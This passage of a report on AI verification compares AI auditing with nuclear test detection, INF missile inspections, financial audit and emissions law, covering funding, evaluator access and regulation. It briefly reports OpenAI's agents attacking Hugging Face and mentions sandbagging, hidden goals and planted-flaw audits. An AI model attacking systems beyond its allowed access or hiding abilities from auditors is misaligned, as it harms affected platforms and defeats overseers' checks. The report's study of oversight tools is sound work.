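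*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) puts the network's detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared. In February 2026 a US official accused China of hiding a much smaller test in June 2020 by decoupling it, which China denies. *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* (Deccan Chronicle) reports that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak for the CTBTO to judge their cause. On 30 September, 67 years after Latter's calculation, the United States blew up conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn what a decoupled test looks like (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The network is mature enough to detect ordinary tests above 500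 tonnes, but not to rule out small, hidden ones.

### At the factory gate

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was the first US treaty to allow American inspectors on Soviet soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Western negotiators had been asking for such inspections since 1958. In early 1963 Kennedy wanted 8 to 10 a year to monitor a test ban. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3, and they never agreed on a number.

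The Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk was the hardest site to check. It had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway cars. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres.

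American engineers had a head start. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), the Pentagon urgently requested a full-scale model of a monitored factory gate in 1986, and Sandia built one in three months, mostly from ordinary parts. Its road scales were essentially those that highway departments use for lorries, and its infrared beams resembled those on lift doors. Vehicles too small or too light to hold a missile could drive straight out, so inspectors only needed to examine the others.

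*The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, a case study by Henrietta Toivanen for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, finds that engineers developed the treaty's verification methods before negotiators raised the subject. This preparation had an important effect, but only after politics had shifted. By July 1987 the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspection in principle, and the methods were available.

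American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, a month after the treaty took effect. They didn't yet have CargoScan, the giant X-ray machine that would show which missile was inside a canister. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (Lifflander, 2015), an account by one of the inspectors, says CargoScan was the only part of the verification system behind schedule. Meanwhile, the inspectors had the right to open and inspect eight randomly chosen canisters a year.

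This could deter cheating but could not guarantee catching it, so the inspectors still wanted the X-ray machine. If, for illustration, the factory had shipped 80 missiles a year and five of them were banned, eight random openings would have caught at least one about 42% of the time.

In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready. The Soviets disagreed because they worried the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel or reveal details of its design. The dispute held up one missile for more than a week in March. The Soviets eventually took the lid off its canister, the inspectors counted three stages by torchlight, and the missile left without a scan. Officials settled the remaining differences, and scanning began by the end of the month. By then the regime had run for about 20 months without its most advanced tool.

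### Warheads that inspectors may not see

INF inspectors checked missiles rather than warheads because, as Sandia explained, warheads are too small to identify easily. A treaty to dismantle warheads would also have to let inspectors confirm that an object headed for the dismantling plant is a real warhead, without letting them see how it works.

The United States proposed dismantling warheads after the Second World War but shelved the idea in the mid-1960s, when limits on launchers and tests became more popular. It still ran a field test in 1967, in which fake weapons often fooled inspectors who had little access, while those with more access learned classified information.

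Engineers have since tried to avoid this trade-off with an information barrier. A detector measures the object's radiation, a computer checks whether it has agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the inspector sees only a red or green light. But the inspector has to be sure that the owner hasn't rigged the light, and the owner has to be sure that the device doesn't leak or store the measurements. Each therefore wants to build the device, or at least take it apart. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 and produced prototypes, but never put them into use.

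In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without ever recording its secret design. The inspector fires neutrons through the object at an array of detectors. If a genuine warhead would give *cᵢ* counts in detector *i*, the owner secretly preloads that detector with *N* − *cᵢ* counts. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about *N*, which reveals nothing about its design, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspector randomly decides which set of preloaded detectors to use on which object, so the owner can't prepare a special set for a fake. Researchers have since tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes.

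It is hard to say how much of this sixty-year wait is due to technical problems. No treaty has required authentication, including New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February 2026. So no government has had to decide whether a prototype was good enough. Research can take a tool through the early stages of maturity, but the tool can't reach the last stage until someone wants to use it.

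### Company accounts and airlines

Accountants had workable methods long before the law required anyone to use them. British investors sent accountants to check American businesses in the nineteenth century, and by the late 1920s most companies on the New York Stock Exchange chose to be audited. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies selling shares to the public to have independently audited accounts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created a regulator and required listed companies to report regularly. When a senator at a 1933 hearing asked who audited the auditors, Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, said their conscience did.

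Compulsory audits could still miss obvious frauds. In 1938 investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Its auditors had approved the accounts for years. They had followed normal practice, which didn't require them to look at the stock in the warehouses or ask customers to confirm what they owed. The profession made both checks standard in 1939.

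Public oversight of auditors came only after another scandal. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in outside partnerships. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. Less than eight months after the bankruptcy, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act restricted such non-audit work and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

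Financial audit still has no simple error rate. The PCAOB's staff reported that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The share of false accounts is probably far lower, because the board deliberately picks many riskier audits to review and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. Financial audit does not meet this report's strict definition of maturity, even though investors use it every day.

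Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to skip most of this history. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want early work on other ways to pay auditors, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor can influence the result.

Aviation had an even longer gap between a workable method and its routine use. The Chicago Convention of 1944 left each country to supervise its own airlines, and for decades no outsider systematically checked whether countries did so. In 1990, a Colombian jet ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. After this and other accidents involving foreign airlines, the United States began to assess foreign regulators in 1992. The United Nations' aviation agency began voluntary audits in the mid-1990s and made them compulsory for its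 members in 1999. Its auditors use methods that were already available in 1950: they read laws and records, interview officials and visit sites.

### Early work, disasters and access

Disasters and near-disasters repeatedly shortened the time institutions took to act. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both superpowers more willing to compromise, and they signed the partial test ban the following summer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adds the case of Iraq. IAEA inspectors had concentrated on the sites that countries declared, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite their inspections. After this came to light in 1991, governments greatly strengthened the inspection system.

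These political openings lasted months, while the research took years, so governments could use only what already existed. In 1963 they banned the nuclear tests they could already detect, and in 1987 they had inspection methods ready. This is the best argument for developing AI verification tools before any treaty needs them. However, the histories leave out most of the disasters that led to no reform, and tools developed early can go unused indefinitely if no opening comes, as has happened with warhead authentication.

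Earlier inspection regimes often used access to make up for missing technology. Inspectors opened canisters before they could X-ray them, scientists put a cable beside the bomb when distant readings were in dispute, and accountants began visiting warehouses. Better technology could also reduce the need for access. As Project Vela reduced the estimated number of unexplained events, the United States cut its demand for inspections in the Soviet Union from 20 a year to between 8 and 10. In AI, METR's employee-level access to Anthropic similarly substitutes for tools that could check the company's claims from outside.

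Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could quickly strengthen. This seems more realistic than waiting for a complete set of tools, but the failure of safeguards in Iraq shows the danger of trusting a limited system too much.

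He also reports that the strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because he counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and undiscovered violations wouldn't be counted.

### How far AI resembles missiles

Nuclear inspectors measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can check such measurements against objective standards, and argues that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. This is right about a model's goals, but AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, photograph and seal, so the history of missile inspection is a much better guide to chips than to interpretability. Baker limits his comparison with nuclear arms control to training on large numbers of specialised chips. He thinks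 that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. But he acknowledges one reason for doubt, that states may accept less cost and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons.

A bigger difference is that AI models change much faster than missiles. The 20-centimetre difference between two missile stages at Votkinsk stayed the same from year to year, and the treaty allowed up to 13 years of inspections there. A company can copy a model's weights in hours, retrain the copy in days and replace the model within months. If a new model appears every five months, a 30-year wait for institutions, like the one for nuclear test detection, would span about 70 models. Treaties can become outdated even when weapons change slowly, and one lesson the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists draws from the INF Treaty's collapse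 is to expect weapons technology to keep changing. An AI agreement would need rules about things that stay fairly stable, such as chips and access rights, and procedures for updating the tests.

An AI company can install a new auditing program in days, whereas the test-ban network took 19 years to certify its first 300 facilities. But most of the delay in earlier inspection regimes came before installation, while people argued about whether to allow inspection at all. Software that installs quickly does little to shorten that argument unless it also makes inspection less intrusive.

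Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts human inspectors, who remember whatever they see, with code that both sides can read in full and that releases only the agreed result. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used this approach in a private audit of small models. It could make states and companies much more willing to accept checks. The designers of information barriers for warheads hoped for the same benefit, but found that each side also had to trust the machine running the check. Harack accepts that great powers may not be able to trust today's protected chips to do this.

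Some engineers are trying to repeat the early start that helped the INF Treaty. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company Amodo names Project Vela and the joint test-site measurements of 1988 as models. It is building a pilot system that re-runs declared AI work on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test bed where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support such work. The American side can now begin the technical part without a treaty, much as Sandia did in 1986, but the two governments have not yet set up even the limited inspection system that Baker recommends as a first step.

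## Money, staff and company priorities

Engineers can start building tools to verify compliance with a treaty before one exists, but few funders have paid for this work so far. Interpretability and auditing have much more money, and mainly lack experienced staff and access that only AI companies can grant. Companies readily pay for tools that improve their own models but have much less reason to fund tools that let outsiders check on them.

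### Who pays, and how many people do the work

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety research and another 500 on non-technical work such as governance. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical field therefore grew about 26% a year, close to the 28% an earlier model had projected, according to *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*.

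These counts are rough, because the author works from a list of known organisations, acknowledges missing some, and suspects that academic research has grown faster than the figures show. The counts are also too broad for this report, because only some of the 600 work on interpretability, auditing or verification.

Even so, the field is small compared with the effort that goes into building models. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers for prominent models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The Gemini total alone is twice the estimated number of full-time technical safety researchers in the world, though many of those contributors probably spent only part of their time on Gemini.

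Outsiders can't easily tell how many people work on these tools at the large laboratories. Eight people signed the 2025 statement announcing that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was changing direction, so the team had at least eight members, but that number doesn't indicate its budget.

Funding outside the laboratories is easier to trace because recipients announce it. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, described its two main investment rounds in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. METR published a funding update in August 2026.

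| Recipient | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $50 million, then $150 million in February 2026 | Investors, including Anthropic in the first round |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months | Donors |
| The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | About £15 million at its launch in July 2025 | Governments, companies and charities |
| Research on FlexHEGs | $4.1 million in 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
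| Hardware-enabled mechanisms, partly for verification | $2–10 million expected, announced in 2025 | Longview Philanthropy |

The amounts are not strictly comparable. Investors' money may have to last for years and also pays for sales and product development, while the Alignment Project funds many kinds of alignment research besides the tools discussed here.

Spending on AI development is thousands of times larger than the smallest of these sums. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. At an assumed $25,000 each, even the lower number would have cost about $37 billion, or about 9,000 times what the FlexHEG grants provided that year.

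The US government could change this, but the largest funding figures under discussion are proposals. IFP, a US think tank, wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year, an amount IFP had earlier suggested would support 184 staff. IFP also wants the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation to start programmes on AI verification.

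### How money turns into time

METR has raised money faster than it has added people. In its *November 2025 progress report*, it wrote that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August it had commitments for $71 million. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* puts its staff at around 35 and its highest advertised salary at $503,000. At an assumed average cost of $500,000 per person, the commitments would pay for the existing staff for about four years. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said the shortage was of talent, not money.

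METR has made some progress with hiring. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions recruits from top PhD programmes and contractors who became permanent staff. But the people best able to assess a frontier model are often those AI companies most want to hire, and a non-profit can't offer them shares in a company like Anthropic, which raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion.

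More researchers help most when they can work independently. Different groups can build test models, try rival sensor designs, or run the same audit tool on different flaws. The earlier formula for the wait, *s* + *p*/*n*, assumes that *n* teams finish this shareable work *n* times as fast as one. That is optimistic, because teams duplicate each other's experiments and spend time coordinating. Later recruits also tend to have less experience, and the most promising ideas may already be taken.

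A simple correction is to replace *n* with *n*^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ were 0.5, for illustration, ten teams in the earlier example (two years of serial time and six years of shareable work) would cut the wait from eight years to 3.9, instead of 2.6. Reaching 2.6 years would take a hundred teams.

Training staff also takes time. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, by what it calls optimistic measures. If that number grew at 26% a year, as technical AI safety did, it would take ten years to reach 500. Hiring from other fields would be faster. Baker and colleagues say that experience in computer security research is especially useful, although many of the security experts they interviewed said the problem differs from those they usually face. In ordinary security work, the defender can normally trust somebody, such as the chip's designer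 or the cloud provider, but when a state is cheating, all of them may be working together.

Access to frontier models is the constraint donors can do least to ease. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November 2026 with the evaluators METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and the non-profit Transluce. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, or two person-years of work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Three outside researchers had only six days on site to investigate that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

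A large donation to Transluce would not extend its six weeks of access, because OpenAI decides how much access to give. But money can help an assessor qualify for access, for instance by paying for better security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company considering whether to share its secrets will care about such incidents.

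### Verification hardware as a case of too little money

Funding looks like a bottleneck for verification hardware. IFP says a single top-end AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, while an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The $4.1 million granted for FlexHEGs in 2024 would have bought one rack, with about $1 million left over. It could instead have paid about 14 people for a year, at an assumed $300,000 each, with nothing left for equipment. Adding all the money expected from the 2025 announcement brings the total to between $6 million and $14 million, some of it for purposes other than verification.

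IFP offers Project Vela as the model for a DARPA programme. Vela's $18 million a year around 1960 is roughly $200 million in today's money.

In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the open problems on their list were getting little or no work. The FlexHEG grants were an exception. Companies that trust their suppliers have no commercial need to solve some of the listed problems, such as confirming that a finished chip matches its design.

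IFP suggests prizes for problems with a clear target, such as identifying what chips are doing from their power use. With a prize, the funder pays only for success. But a simple prize gives competitors no hardware in advance, which many of them lack. IFP therefore also proposes a larger contest in which selected teams would each receive a small cluster, agree on mock treaties with one another, and win money for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. This would produce evidence for the fourth rung of maturity, where someone is trying to defeat the tool.

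More money would probably shorten development considerably, since several teams could build competing devices at once. It would speed up the later steps less. Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting a device first, then having top experts attack it, and only then manufacturing it, partly because the few organisations able to do the later steps have limited time. If the experts find a flaw, the designers have to fix it before mass production, however large the budget.

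### Tools that have a buyer

Interpretability attracts investors because it can improve a product. Goodfire sells a platform for examining what a model has learned, correcting its behaviour and monitoring it in use. The company says it halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using interpretability in training. It has also found new biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying the internals of a medical model. A customer can check either result without knowing whether the same methods would expose a model's hidden goal.

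OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire suggests how valuable interpretability tools could become. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, as OpenAI staff struggled to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. They discussed a price more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. A sale to OpenAI could have left rival companies and outside auditors without access to Goodfire's tools.

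Goodfire's work at OpenAI differs from an ordinary audit. Goodfire will monitor training runs and help debug them, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some. To thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little evidence of their safety.

Tools designed for outsiders have a harder time finding customers. IFP describes verification technology as too far from commercial use for industry to develop on its own. The general public would benefit most from a trustworthy audit or a verified treaty, but it does not buy AI services in bulk or decide what a laboratory's engineers work on.

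Competition makes this worse. Suppose a safety check costs a company $30 million, and each company that runs it saves all five companies in the industry $20 million apiece by making a damaging accident less likely. A company acting alone pays $30 million to save itself $20 million, so it has a reason to skip the check. If all five run it, each pays $30 million and saves $100 million. IFP makes the same point about security measures that are too costly for one company but worthwhile for the group, and argues that verification would help companies coordinate on them. But nobody wants to fund the verification tools alone either.

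Priorities inside a company can also shift without any change in its budget, as Anthropic's isolated research environment and OpenAI's superalignment team both showed.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy, as Enron's auditor did. The non-profits that assess AI companies have mostly avoided fees. METR is funded by donations, and OpenAI pays Transluce no fee for its work there, covering only computing costs, equipment and office space. Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue in 2025, and those from OpenAI employees another 6%. The donors attached no conditions, and Transluce gives no funder control over its findings. But the donors work for companies that Transluce might assess,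 and many may own shares in them.

METR has faced a more serious accusation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a Substack writer's claim that wealth from Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund METR through philanthropic organisations. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, says the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The writer also called METR's reviews curiously positive, but in them METR has several times judged Anthropic's safety claims more harshly than Anthropic did. Those judgments don't show where METR's money came from, and METR could best answer that by publishing a full list of its large donors and their holdings.

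Control over access may matter more than money. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who work on its premises and decides whether to grant requests for more information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full report. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way.

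In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for such assessments yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. thezvi welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

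Some terms do protect the assessors. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how each refusal affected its conclusions. If assessors consistently publish these details, readers can at least see where the evidence is limited.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, would face a waiting period. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods. In a field this small, though, waiting periods keep some of the most qualified people out of auditing for a time.

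Paying auditors differently could make them less dependent on particular clients. For example, all the large developers could pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to hire auditors and assign them to companies. This would protect auditors from losing work after a critical report. Companies would still have to grant them access, or governments would have to require it.

### Insurers and government buyers

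Insurers could provide the missing demand, since they lose money when a developer's safety claims are wrong. If an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and puts the chance of having to pay the full amount at 1% a year, its expected cost is $10 million a year. A $2 million audit pays for itself if the repairs it prompts reduce that chance to 0.8%.

For this calculation, the insurer needs to know how much an audit reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The insurer could start requiring audits without that evidence and later compare claims from audited and unaudited companies. But there are only a handful of frontier developers and few large claims, so learning much from the comparison would take many years.

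Uncertainty about who is insured against AI risks also holds the market back. Brundage and colleagues say governments should quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude these risks from policies. Either decision would make it clearer who bears the losses and therefore who has a reason to pay for an audit. They also want governments to require explicit AI cover from the frontier companies they buy from. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they stand to gain from demand for audits and insurance, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

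Insurance is a poor source of demand for tools aimed at the worst risks. An insurer that has sold $1 billion of cover loses $1 billion whether the damage comes to $1 billion or $1 trillion. It has good reason to care about moderately large losses, such as those from faulty medical advice or a data breach, but too little reason to pay for tests that matter only in a catastrophe.

Governments can create demand for audits more directly by buying only from companies that have been audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, with the strictest conditions in areas such as health and defence. The audit would have to cover the whole company, because the models behind the Hugging Face attack were unreleased and a test of the product on sale would have missed them. The requirement would most influence companies that earn a lot from government contracts.

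### Is commercial demand already enough?

The market could plausibly supply these tools without much help. Goodfire argues that its customers want to design, edit and debug models reliably before trusting them with important work. That need should grow as companies give AI more responsibility. Accidents also increase demand. After its security breaches, OpenAI approached Goodfire, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes OpenAI's new assessments to political pressure after the same events. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

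Even verification hardware has some commercial uses. Baker and colleagues point out that some security features are already common in AI chips because customers want protection from hackers. They also suggest that if exporters could prove how their chips were being used, the US government might replace some of its broad export bans with narrower rules, which could let American companies sell more chips.

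This argument is strong for research and early adoption but weak for validation. Anyone with a set of questions and correct answers can measure whether a tool has reduced hallucinations, but a buyer has no similar way to tell whether a tool misses 5% or 50% of hidden goals. A vendor that spends millions to measure this may get an embarrassing result, while a competitor that never runs the test can keep advertising its tool as effective. Even where private money is plentiful, philanthropists and governments can therefore add the most by funding large tests on models with deliberately planted flaws, the publication of failures, and testing by people who try to defeat the tools.

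The commercial case for hardware that verifies treaty compliance depends mostly on what governments do. A chip designer has little reason to let a rival state check its customers' work unless this helps it sell chips. Nvidia's new requirement that some overseas customers install tracking software suggests that the industry can move quickly when its sales are at stake.

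## Regulation and standards

Governments could create much of the missing demand for safety tools by requiring companies to use them. But a law can't easily require a test that doesn't exist, and researchers are slow to build a test that nobody has to pass. Most of the AI safety laws passed by late 2026 avoid this circular problem by requiring companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents. These laws create some work for auditors, but they give nobody a strong reason to measure how often audits miss something.

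### Disclosure first

In 2025 Amodei argued against requiring companies to give their models an "AI MRI", although he badly wanted one to exist. The practice was so undeveloped that he thought it unclear what such a law should require. He proposed making companies disclose their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which behaved more responsibly.

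Amodei runs a company that stricter rules would restrict, but events since then support him. A law written in early 2025 would probably have named sparse autoencoders as the method to use. Google DeepMind made them a lower priority that March, and Anthropic's main new method of 2026 works quite differently.

Under disclosure rules, a company can truthfully report running a test without saying how well the test works. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring companies to state the measured miss rate of every test they rely on, or to say that nobody has measured it. Companies could comply today, even without mature tools, and insurers and government buyers could compare the answers. Neither California's law nor New York's requires companies to report this.

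### A law that forced an invention

The opposite approach is to set a target that no existing technology can meet and give industry a deadline. Equitable Growth (2016), a US think tank, calls this "technology-forcing" and considers the Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the best-known American example. Congress required new cars to emit 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Lawmakers knew that the technology did not yet exist, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by the emission-control industry's trade association.

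By the late 1950s Eugene Houdry had already invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* recounts how carmakers kept such technology off the market for years, in what the government called a conspiracy, and worked on it seriously only after the 1970 Act. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of dire industry warnings, quotes Lee Iacocca of Ford saying that the bill could prevent continued car production.

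In 1973 William Ruckelshaus, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gave carmakers an extra year but set interim limits, as Time reported. These were strict enough that most 1975 models had converters. More delays followed. An article printed in the Congressional Record in 1975 describes EPA officials weighing public health against fuel economy, car prices and the finances of an industry that produced 16% of national output. The original limits, listed in the EPA's *Milestones*, took effect years late:

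| Pollutant | Limit, grams per mile | Planned model year | Actual model year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 | 6 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 | 18 years |

The Act reduced car pollution even though none of its deadlines were met. Catalytic converters were standard on most new cars within five years, after more than a decade in which hardly any cars had used Houdry's invention. Cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026), though later, stricter rules are partly responsible.

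### What exhaust had that AI lacks

Congress could limit car emissions to 0.41 grams per mile because engineers could already measure exhaust, although they still lacked a device to clean it. Nobody has yet invented a way to measure hidden goals in AI, so if a government banned models that have them, nobody could tell whether a company had complied.

Planted-flaw tests could partly fill this gap. For example, a law could require that, from 2029, a company release a frontier model only if its auditors can find at least 90% of the flaws that an independent team plants in copies of the model. To show this with 95% confidence, the auditors would have to find all of 29 planted flaws, or 45 of 46. Companies could choose their own methods, as carmakers could. The deadline would probably slip, but the tools might still improve much faster than without the law.

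If there were an official test for audit tools, companies would build tools to pass it, and those tools might not find real flaws. In 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and reduce emissions only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Outside researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Even without fraud, an audit tool could do well on planted flaws and badly on natural ones, and auditors have no equivalent of road testing to reveal this.

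Some attempts to force technology have also failed. In 1990 California required that 2% of the cars large manufacturers sold there in 1998 produce no exhaust. Batteries weren't good enough, and the state dropped the target in 1996. The two cases suggest that a deadline works better when someone has already built a crude version of the technology. Automated audits for openly misbehaving models have reached that stage. Methods for detecting a well-hidden ability don't seem to have reached it, like batteries in 1990, since the auditors in the UK's sandbagging game did worse than chance.

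### What the laws required in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

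A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it agree to let qualified outside evaluators test their models, with two main exceptions: models similar to others already shown to be safe, and cases where a company looked for a qualified evaluator early enough but couldn't find one. The second exception is reasonable, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens a rule that might have encouraged more people to become evaluators.

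"State of the art" is also a relative standard. If nobody had a better tool, a company could argue that it met the standard by using one that misses many flaws, like the best tool in *AuditBench*. The Clean Air Act put pressure on engineers because it set absolute limits that even the best available car did not meet.

American states have relied mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) explains. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and creates an oversight office.

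In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits. Large developers must have one every year from 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the safeguards the law requires, including its own published framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. Auditors can do much of this work by reading records and interviewing staff. The law will therefore create more demand for company audits at the lower assurance levels than for better ways to find flaws in models. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*), about the minimum price of an AAL-2 audit. However, the fixed start date does help audit firms plan their hiring.

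### Licensed evaluators

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before the US Congress, addresses the circular problem more directly. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether the framework is good enough, including for models the company uses only internally, and report at least every six months.

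The licensing would work like this:

1. The Commerce Department writes the rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law.
2. An organisation applies with a plan that describes its tests and how it will keep them up to date.
3. The department grants a licence if it finds that the applicant is independent of the industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.
4. Very large developers have one year to hire an evaluator, counting from the first licence granted to an organisation with room for a client.
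5. The department revokes a licence if new technology makes the evaluator's methods obsolete. It also does so if models the evaluator verified prove inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

Companies would therefore only have to pass assessments that a licensed organisation could carry out. Supporters also like the flexibility. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers licensing evaluators to writing detailed technical standards into law, and Fathom, which promotes this kind of verification, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method. The threat of losing a licence may be the most useful part, because it would give evaluators a commercial reason to find out how often their methods fail.

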